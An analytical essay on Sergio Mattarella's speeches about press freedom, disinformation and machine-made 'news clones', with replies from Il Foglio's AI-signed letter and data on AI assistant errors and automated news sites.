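# Sergio Mattarella on AI, disinformation, journalism and democracy

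## Why does Italy's president speak about the press, and what had he argued before AI?

Sergio Mattarella has been President of the Italian Republic since February 2015 and is in his second seven-year term. Members of parliament and delegates from the regions elect the president, who as head of state represents national unity and guards the constitution. The prime minister and cabinet set policy, parliament passes laws, and the president stays out of party politics. Mattarella therefore has very little power over the press or artificial intelligence beyond speaking about them. He has spoken for years about what a democracy needs from its press, and more recently about how artificial intelligence affects the news.

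### The office

Mattarella likes to compare himself to an umpire. He explained the comparison to parliamentary reporters in July 2015, in his *Address by the President of the Republic, Sergio Mattarella*. He cannot veto laws, and he can ask parliament to reconsider a bill only if it clearly conflicts with the constitution. He told the reporters that he has opinions like anyone else, but has a duty to put his opinions aside when the constitution gives the decision to somebody else.

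That leaves the president with what Giovanni Boggero, who teaches public law at the University of Turin, calls the "power of the word", a term from German constitutional law. His study *La difesa della libertà di espressione e i riflessi sulla comunicazione istituzionale* covers Mattarella's first term. Some of this power is formal. Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, president from 1999 to 2006, sent parliament an official message on pluralism in the news in 2002, and the next year he sent a broadcasting law back for a second vote. Mattarella did neither in his first seven years. Boggero finds one formal act by Mattarella that bears on free expression, a pardon for the politician Umberto Bossi, whom a court had convicted of insulting a head of state. Otherwise, Mattarella used speeches, letters and anniversary messages.

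Such words are not binding. In 2015 Mattarella told the reporters he hoped parliament would soon fill the empty seats on the Constitutional Court. Nine years later he asked again, about a seat that had been empty since the previous November, and said he did not know whether people would call this a warning, an exhortation, a suggestion or an invitation. His remarks on news and AI are also appeals that people are free to ignore, and no government policy follows from them. In the 2025 *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella*, he said his aim was to stay within his powers, to reflect, and to urge others to reflect.

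### The Ventaglio

Most of the relevant speeches come from one yearly ceremony, the Ventaglio, or "fan". La Voce di New York's *La cerimonia del ventaglio* (2024) traces it to a joke about the heat in July 1893, when the Chamber of Deputies was working through a long bill on the banks of issue in a temporary hall of iron and wood in the courtyard of its palace. The reporters in the gallery were fanning themselves, and Giuseppe Zanardelli, who presided over the Chamber, remarked that they at least had a fan. The reporters bought him a cheap paper one and signed it. Only about thirty journalists had accreditation at the time, according to the article.

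The journalists' custom of giving a fan lapsed when the Fascist regime dissolved the reporters' association, and it resumed after democracy returned. It reached the Quirinale, the president's palace, almost by accident. Oscar Luigi Scalfaro became president of the Chamber in April 1992 and head of state a month later, just after the Mafia had murdered the judge Giovanni Falcone. The journalists gave him his fan anyway, and his successors have received one since. In their greeting to Mattarella on 30 July 2026, the journalists called the occasion the 133rd anniversary, counting the years since 1893 rather than the ceremonies held. FNSI, the Italian journalists' union, published the text as *Saluto al Ventaglio del Quirinale Sergio Mattarella* (2026).

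The format has hardly changed. The president of the Parliamentary Press Association, the body of journalists who cover parliament, raises several points in an address, and the head of state answers in a speech. Mattarella has said that both the questions and the answers are free, and he uses that freedom. In 2020 he told the association that institutional impartiality did not allow him to speak on some of its points, and in 2023 he declined to let the event become a press conference.

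The journalists choose many of the subjects of these speeches, so they are partly responsible for how prominently the press features in them. They are also a friendly audience for praise of journalism, so Mattarella's reasons for the praise matter more than its warmth. Blitz quotidiano reported that after one Ventaglio speech, the heads of the journalists' union, their professional order and their pension and health funds jointly thanked him for it.

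### From thermometer to antidote

At the Ventaglio ceremony on 26 July 2018, Mattarella described a free press as a thermometer of democracy and information as one of the main democratic counterweights to power, according to a short notice, the Resource Centre on Media Freedom's *Mattarella*. The notice gives the day but not the year, which comes from Xinhua's report of the same ceremony, *Italian president calls for end of spread of hate speech, prejudice* (2018). He used the thermometer comparison again on World Press Freedom Day in 2022, with the war in Ukraine as his example. This time he said that press freedom "together with the freedom of being informed" was the measure of a country's democratic health, as quoted in ANSA's *Press freedom is gauge of country's democracy* (2022).

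Taken alone, the thermometer image makes press freedom only a symptom, so that where reporters are in trouble, other things have probably gone wrong too. But even in 2018, Mattarella wanted more than that from the press. At the same ceremony he complained that distorted uses of the web risked seeding society with "the bacteria of division", and he told politicians and journalists to fight this "virus" and not let it infect them. He was speaking just after a man in Rome had shot a one-year-old Roma girl with an air gun, and his subject was hatred more than falsehood. He later used similar medical terms for false news.

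The press faced a more ordinary threat in November of the same year, when the Five Star Movement, then in government, attacked reporters as "jackals" and worse after they had covered the trial of Rome's mayor. There was also talk of a crackdown on publishers. Mattarella responded without naming the party. He said that he read the papers every morning, and that the opinions he did not share were perhaps more important to him because they gave him something to reflect on, ANSA (2018) reported. According to Boggero, Mattarella habitually responds to provocation this way, waiting a little and then answering indirectly at a scheduled event. Mattarella's argument is an old liberal one, that a free press is useful even to readers who think it is wrong.

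He gave his fullest account of what the press is for at the 2019 Ventaglio, in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella* (2019). He recalled the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the United States Supreme Court let newspapers print secret documents on the Vietnam War. He quoted at length from Justice Hugo Black, who wrote that the press exists to serve the governed, not the governors, and that the founders took away the government's power to censor the press so that the press could go on censuring the government. Mattarella then said that citizens should be the first to defend this freedom, because free information lets them form informed and critical opinions. He added that journalists must always put checking the news ahead of the desire for a scoop.

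By 2023 false information had become central to Mattarella's argument. In the *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella* (2023), delivered at that summer's ceremony, he said that print required people to be able to read, while radio and television required the critical ability to judge what they heard. The web requires both digital literacy and a critical sense, he argued, and without them propaganda can take the place of facts. He also noted that having many channels does not necessarily mean having varied content. He called free and independent information "the antidote" to the disinformation that spreads on a massive scale through digital communications.

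Mattarella treats falsehood as a serious danger but rejects the most obvious remedy, an authority that rules on what is false. He argued that journalists certify to the public that their accounts match the facts, and that having outside bodies certify which information is lawful would be misleading and contradict the constitution. He also warned against subjecting the press to wishful, "if not confused", schemes of control.

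### The speech of 24 July 2024

Mattarella made this argument most fully at the next year's Ventaglio. In the prepared text that ANSA published, he began with "Democracy is, first of all, knowledge", and then described three freedoms. The first is freedom of opinion. The second is freedom of information, by which he meant the freedom to criticise and to set out facts. The third is the reader's "right to be informed, in a correct manner".

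This third item is the unusual one. Article 21 of the Italian Constitution gives everyone the right to express their thoughts freely in speech, in writing and by any other means, and forbids the state to license or censor the press. These provisions protect the speaker, and the text contains no right to receive accurate information. Mattarella adds that right for readers and puts it beside the journalist's freedom. Press freedom then has to serve readers too, so it requires more than letting a newspaper print nonsense without interference, because someone has a duty to tell readers the truth.

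Mattarella called information an "antibody" against distortions of reality, and said the duty to counter them falls first on journalists. He based this duty on the 1963 law that set up the journalists' professional order. Under that law, journalists have an insuppressible right to inform and criticise, within limits that protect other people, and a binding obligation to respect "the substantial truth of the facts". For Mattarella, the right and the obligation belong together. He described journalists as exercising a constitutional function under Article 21.

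It is less clear how a citizen could enforce this right to correct information. Unlike a right against censorship, which requires the state to stop censoring, it requires someone to supply the information, and Mattarella did not suggest that a reader could sue a careless newspaper for failing to do so. He uses the right to explain why journalists have duties of accuracy and why the state should support many different outlets. He applied the same reasoning to the large digital platforms, which he said now carry most news while behaving as if they had fewer obligations.

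Mattarella then said that challenges, intimidation and assaults were becoming more frequent against people documenting facts, which is exactly what journalism is. In his view, reporters don't have to go easy on anyone. They bring to light what others have neglected, gather the public's complaints, and give people a way to take part and to call on the institutions. He quoted a line he attributed to Tocqueville, that democracy is the power of an informed people, and drew from it the conclusion that made the headlines.

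That is why, he said, any act against free information is a subversive act against the Republic, and so is "ogni sua riduzione a fake news" (every reduction of it to fake news). The English report by ANSA (2024) left out the words about fake news. The Catholic news agency SIR, in its report *Mattarella*, kept them but translated them as an attempt to "distort" the free press into fake news. The Italian can mean that, but it can also mean dismissing honest reporting as fake news. The second reading seems more likely, since he had just been talking about people who harass reporters for recording what they see. If so, the sentence is mostly about intimidation, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a condemnation of fabricated news.

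### Two ways to lose the facts

"Subversive" is a strong word for a president who is meant to be impartial, but it follows from an argument that can be roughly pieced together from his speeches of 2019 and 2024. In a democracy, citizens judge those who hold power, and they can judge only what they know about. Few can investigate for themselves, so most of what they know about public affairs comes from reporting. Someone who beats up a reporter, or frightens an editor into dropping a story, therefore also harms the citizens who would have read it, because they lose information they need to judge those in power.

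The argument holds up fairly well, and it requires only that people have no better way of finding out, not that the press be noble. But people can fail to learn the facts in two different ways, and Mattarella's speeches don't separate them as clearly as they should. First, the facts may never reach people, because a government has censored them or a thug has scared off the person who was going to report them. Justice Black, the Five Star threats, the assaults on reporters and, on the likelier reading, the "subversive act" all concern this problem. Second, the facts may arrive among so many falsehoods that readers cannot tell them apart. In his New Year message for 2016, which Boggero quotes, Mattarella had already complained of a public debate that becomes a "permanent ring" in which truth and falsification blur. The antidote of 2023 and the antibody of 2024 are responses to this second problem.

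Only the second problem, falsehood, leads to artificial intelligence. AI can write false stories without silencing anyone, so a country could fully respect Article 21 while its citizens read invented news. The remedies also differ. Censorship and violence call for restraint by the state and protection by the police. Mattarella's remedies for falsehood are mainly journalists who check facts and readers who can judge what they read, and he has ruled out an official certifier of truth.

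Mattarella's argument therefore depends heavily on journalists, and Boggero criticises him most on this point. He thinks Mattarella set up an artificial contrast, at times almost a caricature, between rigorous professional news and the factories of falsehood online. Mainstream outlets had themselves attributed baseless words and actions to the president, and his press office had to issue corrections. Boggero also argues that Mattarella treats the press mainly as a partner of the democratic institutions, and only marginally as a check on them. The 2019 speech, which quotes Black at length, weakens this second charge. The first is harder to dismiss, and Mattarella has conceded part of it. He has asked reporters not to treat guesses about him as true merely because nobody has denied them, and during the pandemic he criticised the media for giving disproportionate attention to people who rejected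 the health guidance. But rigorous journalism can only counter disinformation if there is enough of it, and he had not explained what happens when newsrooms themselves pass on stories they have not checked.

At the Ventaglio as early as 2019, Mattarella mentioned AI's spread into communication, alongside the dominance of a few digital giants, as a challenge to freedom, dignity and privacy. He did not connect AI with false news in that passage, but he did at the Ventaglio of July 2026.

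## What did Mattarella say about AI-made news in July 2026?

At the Ventaglio of 30 July 2026, Mattarella was responding to an address by Alfonso Raimo, the president of the Parliamentary Press Association. The address, which FNSI published, covered Ukraine and Gaza, elections, migration and wages, and turned to journalism only near the end. Raimo called 2025 the worst year for reporters, with 129 killed, almost half of them in Gaza, which foreign journalists may enter only with the Israeli army. He said threats against journalists in Italy rose by 31 per cent that year. He gave no source for either figure.

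Speaking about AI, Raimo warned that technological power now sits in very few hands, with 99 per cent of humanity as mere users. He said this raises in a new way the question of how disinformation campaigns run with AI and social media can affect democratic life. He found it paradoxical that journalists meet obstruction while social media carry announcements of war and propagandists use AI freely. He said this happens because journalists are "witnesses of truth", a phrase he credited to Mattarella, and people who want to impose a convenient version of events dislike witnesses.

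Raimo's remaining complaints were about Italy. The European Commission had opened proceedings against the country for failing to adopt the EU directive against abusive lawsuits, which are used to intimidate reporters. The parliamentary committee that oversees Rai, the public broadcaster, was still paralysed. The journalists' employment contract had expired more than ten years earlier, and some of his less protected colleagues were earning a few euros an article.

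### The Media Freedom Act and Rai

Mattarella also discussed the press last, after Europe, defence, voter turnout, migration and violent protest at a railway construction site. In *Mattarella challenges the fake pacifists*, the English text of the speech, Mattarella (2026) told Raimo that he agreed with him about the profession out of conviction, not just politeness. He then turned first to European law.

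The European Media Freedom Act is an EU regulation that covers editorial independence, the independence of public broadcasters, and how large platforms treat media content. It binds member states directly, but a state whose own laws conflict with it still has to change them. Most of it has applied since 8 August 2025. Mattarella said the delay in implementing it, "even in Italy", was difficult to understand, because the EU's governments and members of the European Parliament from the same countries had helped to write the rules.

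Mattarella had made the same appeal a year earlier, just before the deadline, as the columnist Vincenzo Vita (2026) pointed out in *Media freedom act, se a Mattarella tocca insistere*. Vita thinks the key provision for Rai is Article 5, on the independence of public service media. A reform of the broadcaster was before a Senate committee at the time. Vita objects that the text would not require a qualified majority for sensitive decisions, so the government would give up its influence over Rai only to regain it by another route. With a higher threshold, the governing parties would need opposition votes. He also criticises the economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, for asking for more government influence on Rai's board, where Vita thinks the government should have none.

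Vita is just as critical of the European Commission. It had opened proceedings against Hungary and admonished Slovakia and Croatia, but he writes that it had otherwise only sent identical letters asking for updates. He believes the Commission wants to keep the support of Giorgia Meloni's government, though he offers no evidence for this. He isn't a neutral observer, since he also writes for the website of Articolo21, an association that had filed a complaint about Italy.

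Mattarella next asked for an end to the paralysis at Rai, which he attributed to the deadlock in the oversight committee. Il Foglio's *Roggero, legal costs, Rai and No Tav* (2026) traces that deadlock to the appointment of Rai's chair and reports that the opposition's members had resigned from the committee together. They had not supported the candidacy of Simona Agnes. Vita's *Rai. Giampaolo Rossi decide anche chi deve essere Presidente dell'azienda?* (2026) reports that Rossi, Rai's chief executive, criticised them for this while presenting the new programme schedule, and objects that a chief executive does not rank above parliament. Mattarella took no side, saying only that the role of information in a democracy, and of public service media above all, must be free from ambiguity.

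These were his most concrete remarks about the media that day. He named a regulation, a date and a committee, and it was clear who had to act, but he asked for nothing comparable on AI.

### Witnesses and clones

Mattarella then said, as he often has, that freedom, information and democracy depend on one another. He called journalists "witnesses to events" and said that anyone who stops them from doing that work harms everybody, because freedom is indivisible. He cited the European Commission's rule-of-law report, in which the Commission told many member states, including Italy, to guarantee press freedom.

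He turned to AI only after this, in a passage that takes up about 120 of the nearly 2,000 words in the English text. He named no company, product or case, gave no figures, and did not mention the EU AI Act, which requires disclosure of some AI-generated content. Editors disagreed about how much the passage mattered. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tailoring laws to individual behaviour amounts to the state abdicating its responsibilities* includes the AI remarks in its opening summary, while Domani's *Mattarella* (2026) introduces the speech with the Media Freedom Act and the Rai committee and leaves AI out.

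Mattarella spoke of machine-produced "cloni di notizie" (clones of news items). He said they are destined to reproduce endlessly on the web without any verification, and that machine translation multiplies them further. He asked whether anyone could think they enrich the cultural and news landscape, and what facts they bear witness to. He then asked, "Esiste forse informazione senza i giornalisti?" ("Does information perhaps exist without journalists?"). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's wire report *Informazione* has the passage in Italian.

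English translations of that last question differ. Il Sole 24 Ore has Mattarella asking whether "information" can exist without journalists. But Italians also use "informazione" for the news and the news media as a whole, and his question makes much more sense as one about news, since other information, such as a train timetable, obviously doesn't need journalists.

He ended the passage by saying that information is not a clone of itself, nor "a caricature of Dolly the sheep". Dolly, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The comparison is loose, because Dolly was a real sheep, not an imitation. "Caricature" suggests that he thinks machine-made news is worse than a clone, something that only resembles news. But a clone needs an original, so if he meant "clone" seriously, he was talking mainly about machines that copy and rework existing stories, and less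 about machines that invent events.

News clones are a different problem from the disinformation campaigns Raimo raised. Those campaigns are meant to deceive, whereas news clones can spread just because a website's operators want more pages at no cost. A clone may even be entirely true. Mattarella did not respond to Raimo's points about AI-run propaganda or the concentration of technological power.

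Mattarella introduced the subject with "As you pointed out" and said the journalists had raised it "recently", although Raimo had said nothing that morning about machines writing the news. Mattarella was probably referring to an earlier statement, but he did not identify it, and "you" could mean Raimo, the association or journalists in general.

Mattarella said that errors in the answers and analyses of AI tools "are beginning to accumulate" in everyday use. He said that freedom, and people's beliefs, values and daily lives, depend in part on free, independent and in-depth information. He described providing it as a duty and responsibility of people who work in the media, rather than of AI companies or legislators. He did not address Raimo's remarks about the expired contract and pay, although a reporter paid a few euros an article would struggle to do in-depth work.

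### What the argument needs

Mattarella mostly asked questions, but they imply at least four claims: AI tools make errors, copies spread without being checked, copies add no knowledge, and news is testimony that a machine cannot give. He did not separate these claims, although they rest on different assumptions and some would weaken much more than others if machines became accurate.

The complaint about errors would disappear. For now, it assumes that people act on AI answers without checking them. "Accumulate" is a fair word, because the number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of answers. If the rate halves while use triples, the number of errors rises by 50%. But a growing total doesn't show whether people are worse informed than before, which depends on the rate and on what they would have read instead. The complaint is also about people asking AI tools questions, not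 about newsrooms or websites generating stories, so it adds little to the argument about clones.

Copying without verification is a fault in how people publish. An editor could check every machine-written story, and a careless editor can reprint a false story without AI. Mattarella assumes that nobody checks the stories. Better machines would reduce the damage, but even a machine that copies perfectly would repeat the original's mistakes.

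Readers can also mistake copies of a story for confirmation of it. If three reporters work independently and each gets one story in ten wrong, all three will be wrong about the same story only about once in a thousand. Three copies of a single report will be wrong one time in ten, but a reader who finds them on three websites may feel as sure of the story as if three reporters had confirmed it independently.

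An AI translation distorted Mattarella's own speech. In the full English text, labelled "Translated by AI", he appears to accuse those who practise and preach the Constitution of attacking it. He had accused those who practise and preach violence, as the news report in Il Foglio, also a machine translation, correctly says. Anyone who copied the full text into another article would have repeated nearly the opposite of what he meant. The English summary from 9Colonne, a news agency, credits Pope Francis with views on migration that Mattarella had attributed to Leo XIV, though a human editor could easily have made that mistake.

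Mattarella's claim that copies add no knowledge is almost true by definition, and greater accuracy would only make it truer, since a perfect copy contains nothing new. But a copy can bring a fact to someone who didn't have it. Machine translation is the clearest example, though Mattarella counted it among the things that make the problem worse. It lets someone who knows no Italian read his whole speech, even if the translation contains mistakes. His claim also doesn't apply to a program that searches thousands of court records and finds a pattern nobody had noticed, because that isn't copying. He did not make the stronger complaint that copies take readers and income from the newsroom that paid for the original reporting, which would hold even for accurate copies.

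Greater accuracy would not answer Mattarella's question about what facts the clones bear witness to. The reasoning seems to be that news is what a witness reports. A language model used to report on a trial was not in the courtroom and spoke to nobody who was, so it can only repeat what somebody else saw or heard. This assumes that news begins with a person who was there, or who asked someone who was. That is nearly always right for a trial or a war, but less so for an earthquake notice that a program writes from a seismometer's reading. The same reasoning would also count against journalists who rewrite agency copy at a desk, because they have witnessed nothing either, and a good deal of newsroom work is like that.

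The claim is more convincing if it is about responsibility. Readers can ask a reporter how she knows something, and the 1963 law that Mattarella cited in 2024 obliges her to respect the truth of the facts. A program can't take on that obligation, although the publisher who uses it can. If responsibility is the point, somebody has to find things out first-hand and be accountable for them, however good machines get at writing. This supports most of what Mattarella was arguing when he asked about news without journalists, but it isn't an objection to a reporter who sits through the trial, takes the notes, and lets a machine write the story before checking it herself.

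## How was the warning about AI-made news received, and does it stand up?

Most of the Ventaglio speech of July 2026 was about Italian politics, and most news outlets covered it that way. *Mattarella alla cerimonia del Ventaglio* (Pietrafitta, 2026), a report for the news agency LaPresse, led with Mattarella's hope that electoral tensions would not distract from the country's problems. It also highlighted his remark on Mario Roggero, a jeweller whose conviction had started an argument about self-defence. Il Fatto Quotidiano put the deadlock at Rai in its headline. Il Foglio presented the speech as a rebuke to the parties of both left and right, and did not mention AI until its last paragraph.

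The few outlets that gave AI more space disagreed about what Mattarella meant. Il Foglio took the passage as an appeal to journalists to be careful with AI. Il Sole 24 Ore, which included the news clones in its summary, took it as a warning that misuse of AI could threaten press freedom. His closing words, on the duty of people who work in the media, support Il Foglio's reading. But many of the copies he complained about involve no journalist, so an appeal to journalists can't do much about them.

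Press-freedom campaigners welcomed the speech warmly but said nothing about AI. In *Media Freedom Act. Il richiamo di Mattarella non rimanga senza risposta*, posted the same day, Giulietti (2026) thanked the president "for the umpteenth time". Giulietti, a former president of FNSI, complained that the government has always claimed to comply with the European Media Freedom Act while abusive lawsuits have increased and fair pay for freelancers exists only on paper. He predicted that people would now try to water down Mattarella's words, and called on parties and unions to take the matter to the European institutions. Vita, writing ten days after the speech, also discussed only the regulation and Rai, and complained of a deathly silence around the regulation.

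Neither FNSI nor the Order of Journalists, the profession's official body, appears to have replied to the AI passage, but both had already taken similar positions. In written evidence to the Chamber of Deputies, FNSI (2025) said the worst possible scenario would be AI replacing some or all of the journalists in a newsroom. It also argued that employees have a right to see their publishers' contracts with AI companies. VareseNews (2025) reported that the Order's new professional code makes it a duty to defend free expression and the right to information. Riccardo Sorrentino, presenting the code, said that freedom of information belonged to the public and was not a privilege of journalists, which is very close to Mattarella's right to be informed.

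FNSI's reasoning differs from Mattarella's, though. The union said AI can't replace professional journalists because even writing a headline is creative intellectual work, whereas Mattarella argued that journalists witness events. The union's argument covers more jobs, including those of desk editors, who don't witness events, but it is weaker because software already writes usable headlines. Mattarella's argument holds however well software writes, because someone still has to attend events such as trials.

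Mattarella's warning about AI probably drew no response because he was telling journalists something they already believed. Campaigners, by contrast, could use his remarks on the Media Freedom Act against the government.

### Il Foglio's AI writes back

The fullest reply came from Il Foglio, a small national daily that had experimented publicly with AI. In March 2025 it launched *Il Foglio AI*, a four-page insert that ran for a month. AI wrote the articles and headlines, and according to the editor, Claudio Cerasa, the journalists only asked it questions and read the answers. The paper later kept the insert as a weekly feature. It also publishes AI translations of its articles in English.

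Il Foglio's *Notes to Mattarella on the relationship between journalism and AI* (2026) appeared on 31 July, the day after the speech. It is a first-person open letter to the president, signed as the newspaper's AI, with no human author named. Somebody at Il Foglio must have asked for the text and decided to print it, so it makes sense to treat the arguments as the newspaper's.

According to the letter, there can indeed be no news without journalists, but better journalism is possible with AI. Medicine likewise needs doctors, and nobody thinks MRI scanners are meant to replace them. A reporter who has witnessed something can use AI to find a document, compare statements, reconstruct a timeline or search an archive.

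Il Foglio's main defence is that clones are older than AI. It says newsrooms were already copying and pasting, rewriting agency headlines, passing off press releases as articles and leaving sources unchecked. Its letter jokes that some of the sheep "were already grazing in analogue newsrooms". The newspaper concludes that the fault lies with whoever publishes, because the byline, the responsibility and the decision to publish all remain human. In its view, a paper that misuses AI is failing to use a new tool properly.

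It also describes a paradox in defending journalism from automation. Transcribing, summarising and looking up dates are useful, but the core of the profession is going to places, cultivating sources and asking hard questions. If software takes over the mechanical work, reporters could have more time for the rest.

Il Foglio agrees with Mattarella on testimony. It also grants that AI tools make errors, and replies only that people made errors before AI did. This is true, but readers can't tell from it whether to trust people or AI tools more.

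The letter doesn't directly answer Mattarella's claim that copies add no knowledge, but it gives good examples of things AI can do besides copying. A program that compares a minister's statements over ten years may well find something new. The MRI comparison works less well, because a language model that rewrites news agency copy doesn't measure anything, whereas a scanner measures something in the patient that the doctor could not see.

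Mattarella was complaining about machine-made news and did not ask newspapers to keep transcription for humans, so the argument about the paradox mostly doesn't apply to him. Whether automation gives reporters more time also depends on their employers. A publisher who saves two hours of a reporter's day can send the reporter out to find a story, or can employ fewer reporters, which FNSI fears.

Il Foglio's strongest point is that someone has to be accountable for a story, which is also the best version of Mattarella's own argument. But the newspaper doesn't quite meet that standard here. Its letter says "the byline remains human" but has no human byline. It also says readers need to know who commissioned a text, which sources went into it, who is responsible for it and how much oversight it had. The letter's AI signature and the note that AI translated it don't provide that information.

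### How often are AI answers wrong?

Mattarella offered no figures for his claim that errors in AI answers are accumulating, though public broadcasters had published some figures nine months earlier. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a test for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters, including Rai, in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists graded about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

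Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. That headline figure isn't an error rate, because a true answer could still fail for citing the wrong source. Serious sourcing problems affected 31 per cent of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts, affected 20 per cent, and this is the figure most relevant to Mattarella's complaint. Some answers still named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

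One in five is a lot for anyone who relies on these tools. If the errors were independent, someone who asked five questions would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one seriously inaccurate answer (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). But there are reasons to be cautious about the number. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they were grading answers that often drew on their own reporting. They also collected the answers in May and June 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

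The BBC had run a similar test a few months before the study, which gives some idea of the trend. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent. That is a quick improvement, but the number of faulty answers would still have risen if use of the tools grew by more than about 38 per cent over the same period.

In the larger study, Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than twice the share of any of the other three assistants, largely because of poor sourcing. A gap that large suggests that much of the problem is fixable.

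Il Foglio's remark about human error has more support than the letter offers. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, asked people who had been sources for newspaper stories to check those stories. The sources found factual errors in 52 per cent of the Italian stories, 48 per cent of the American ones and 60 per cent of the Swiss ones. Many such errors are small, like a wrong job title, so comparing 52 per cent with the chatbots' 20 per cent doesn't show that chatbots are more accurate. Still, Mattarella's contrast between fallible machines and reliable reporters needs evidence that the reporters are more reliable, and he gave none.

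However, a source can see a newspaper's error in print and ask for a correction, while a chatbot's error may appear in one private conversation, where the person it concerns will never find it.

### One sentence, three translations

The full text of Mattarella's speech contains a mistranslation in which people who practise the Constitution are the ones attacking it. This is relevant to his complaint that machine translation multiplies the clones. Il Foglio's news story correctly identifies those who practise violence as the attackers. Il Sole 24 Ore's version, also produced by AI, keeps violence as the attacker but puts the people in a list at the end of the sentence, with no clear link to the rest.

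The likely cause is a pronoun. Italian "la" can stand for either "violenza" or "Costituzione", since both are feminine. The three English versions suggest that Mattarella said something like "those who practise it" soon after naming the Constitution. A human translator would understand "it" to mean violence, because the previous sentence is about violence and a head of state is unlikely to condemn people for practising the Constitution.

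An attentive editor would have caught this, because it makes no sense to say that people attack the Constitution by preaching it. The label "Translated by AI" warned readers of possible mistakes but did not correct this one, and Il Foglio's news story had the right meaning on the same day. The newspaper's editing is therefore as much to blame as the software, which follows from the letter's argument about responsibility.

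One mistranslated sentence in a speech of nearly 2,000 words shows that such errors get into print, but not how often. The example was also chosen because it went wrong, and two other machine translations of the same sentence avoided the error.

### Websites without an editor

Il Foglio's reply is weakest on sites that no journalist runs, because the letter assumes a newspaper with an editor, a reputation and an address. Italian news sites usually have these. Blitz quotidiano prints its registration number with the Rome court at the foot of its pages. If such a site publishes nonsense, readers know whom to blame. But "the decision to publish remains human" is barely true of a site whose owner set up a program once and left it to post articles by itself.

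An automated news site is cheap to set up. In a set of slides, Padovese, who works for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, cites an experiment that The Wall Street Journal published in April 2024. Jack Brewster, who ran it, launched an automated local news site with a political slant of his choosing in two days, for 105 dollars and with no special skills. The site could publish thousands of articles a day. Nearly all of them were uncredited rewrites of real news outlets' work, which makes them clones in exactly Mattarella's sense.

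The argument that copying predates AI fails because labour costs used to limit copying. A person who rewrites agency copy might manage twenty articles in a day, and someone has to pay for that day. Copying with AI may be equally lazy, but each extra article costs almost nothing, so a site can make money from pages that hardly anyone reads.

NewsGuard has counted such sites since May 2023, when it found 49. By May 2025 it had found 1,271, in 16 languages including Italian. Its analysts add a site only if it meets four conditions: a substantial share of the content clearly comes from AI, there is strong evidence that nobody checks it properly, an ordinary reader could think journalists produced it, and the site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. One giveaway is a chatbot's error message left in an article.

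The count is a minimum because the method catches careless operators but misses those who delete the error messages. The total is also well over a year old. Part of the increase may come from NewsGuard searching harder. The company sells its ratings to advertisers, who want to keep their ads off such sites, so it benefits when people take the problem seriously. Even so, the four conditions closely match Mattarella's description, especially his complaint that nobody verifies the copies.

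The number of sites doesn't show how many people read them. In March 2026 Silvestro Ramunno, president of the Order in Emilia-Romagna, warned of a "synthetic tsunami" in *Relazione del presidente Silvestro Ramunno* and said that machines might already be producing more content than people. There is some support for this. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the search marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles. It found that AI-written articles overtook human ones in November 2024, after which their share levelled off. The sample covered articles of all kinds, not just news, and detectors make mistakes. But Graphite classed 86 per cent of the articles that appeared in Google's search results as human-written.

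## How does he think manipulation threatens citizens' judgment, and what does he want done?

Thousands of copied articles do limited harm if hardly anyone reads them. Mattarella's larger worry is that people who manipulate information can steer what citizens think and how they vote. He was already asking in 2024 whether this was possible, and in Florence on 26 October 2026 he said that it evidently now was.

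### From Bari to Florence

Mattarella made both speeches at the Festival of the Regions, where Italy's regional governments meet. He spoke mostly in questions at the third festival, in Bari on 20 October 2024 (Mattarella, 2024, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alla cerimonia di apertura*). He asked whether people could tolerate the fabrication of false news to influence public opinion, even in how it votes. He also asked whether they could permit an unrestrained race to grab data about people's lives, for profit and to influence "every kind of choice" they make.

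Two years later, in the Florence text that appears in Italian Network's *ITALIANI.ITALIANI ALL'ESTERO* (2026), he moved from asking to asserting. He said it is already evident that manipulated information can influence public opinion and direct people's choices, not only their purchases. He named false news spread online as one means.

That sentence mentions the web and not AI, although it closes a passage on AI. Just before it, Mattarella warned that democracy could suffer if people merely watched computing power expand in every direction. He seems to be using online manipulation as a precedent, suggesting that if the web can already do this much, more powerful systems could do more. The warning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that AI has changed anybody's vote.

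He had also been more guarded about the public's weakness ten months earlier, when he told Italy's ambassadors on 15 December 2025 that disinformation tends to corroborate the "presumed vulnerability" of public opinion in democratic countries (Quirinale, 2025, English translation). By "presumed" he seems to mean that citizens are harder to fool than they look, and that disinformation aims partly to make democracies seem gullible. In Florence he treated the vulnerability as fact. Both views can be true if some people are easily swayed and most are not, but he has never said how many people he thinks are easily swayed.

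Across these speeches, Mattarella describes three ways citizens can lose control of their own judgment: people spread falsehoods online, a few owners control what everyone sees, and citizens let machines think for them. He often does not separate these, but each could happen without the others.

### Falsehoods online

Mattarella gave his most concrete examples to a group of secondary-school students on 15 November 2024, at the anniversary of an organisation that brings newspapers into classrooms. The transcript is the Quirinale's *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica alla cerimonia in occasione del venticinquesimo anniversario* (2024). He told them that some people still think the earth is flat, with satellites going round it. He remembered schoolmates with polio, which vaccination later eliminated, and said measles was returning because vaccination had fallen below the safe level.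 He also said people were treating the web as their family doctor.

At the Ventaglio of 30 July 2025, Mattarella said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had understandably disoriented the public, and that a "skilful and perverse" effort to spread false news had made this worse. He also said that nobody can claim a freedom to lie, because freedom of opinion doesn't alter the facts. In his December speech he described manipulative information as part of "hybrid conflicts", in which hostile states use other means alongside or instead of force.

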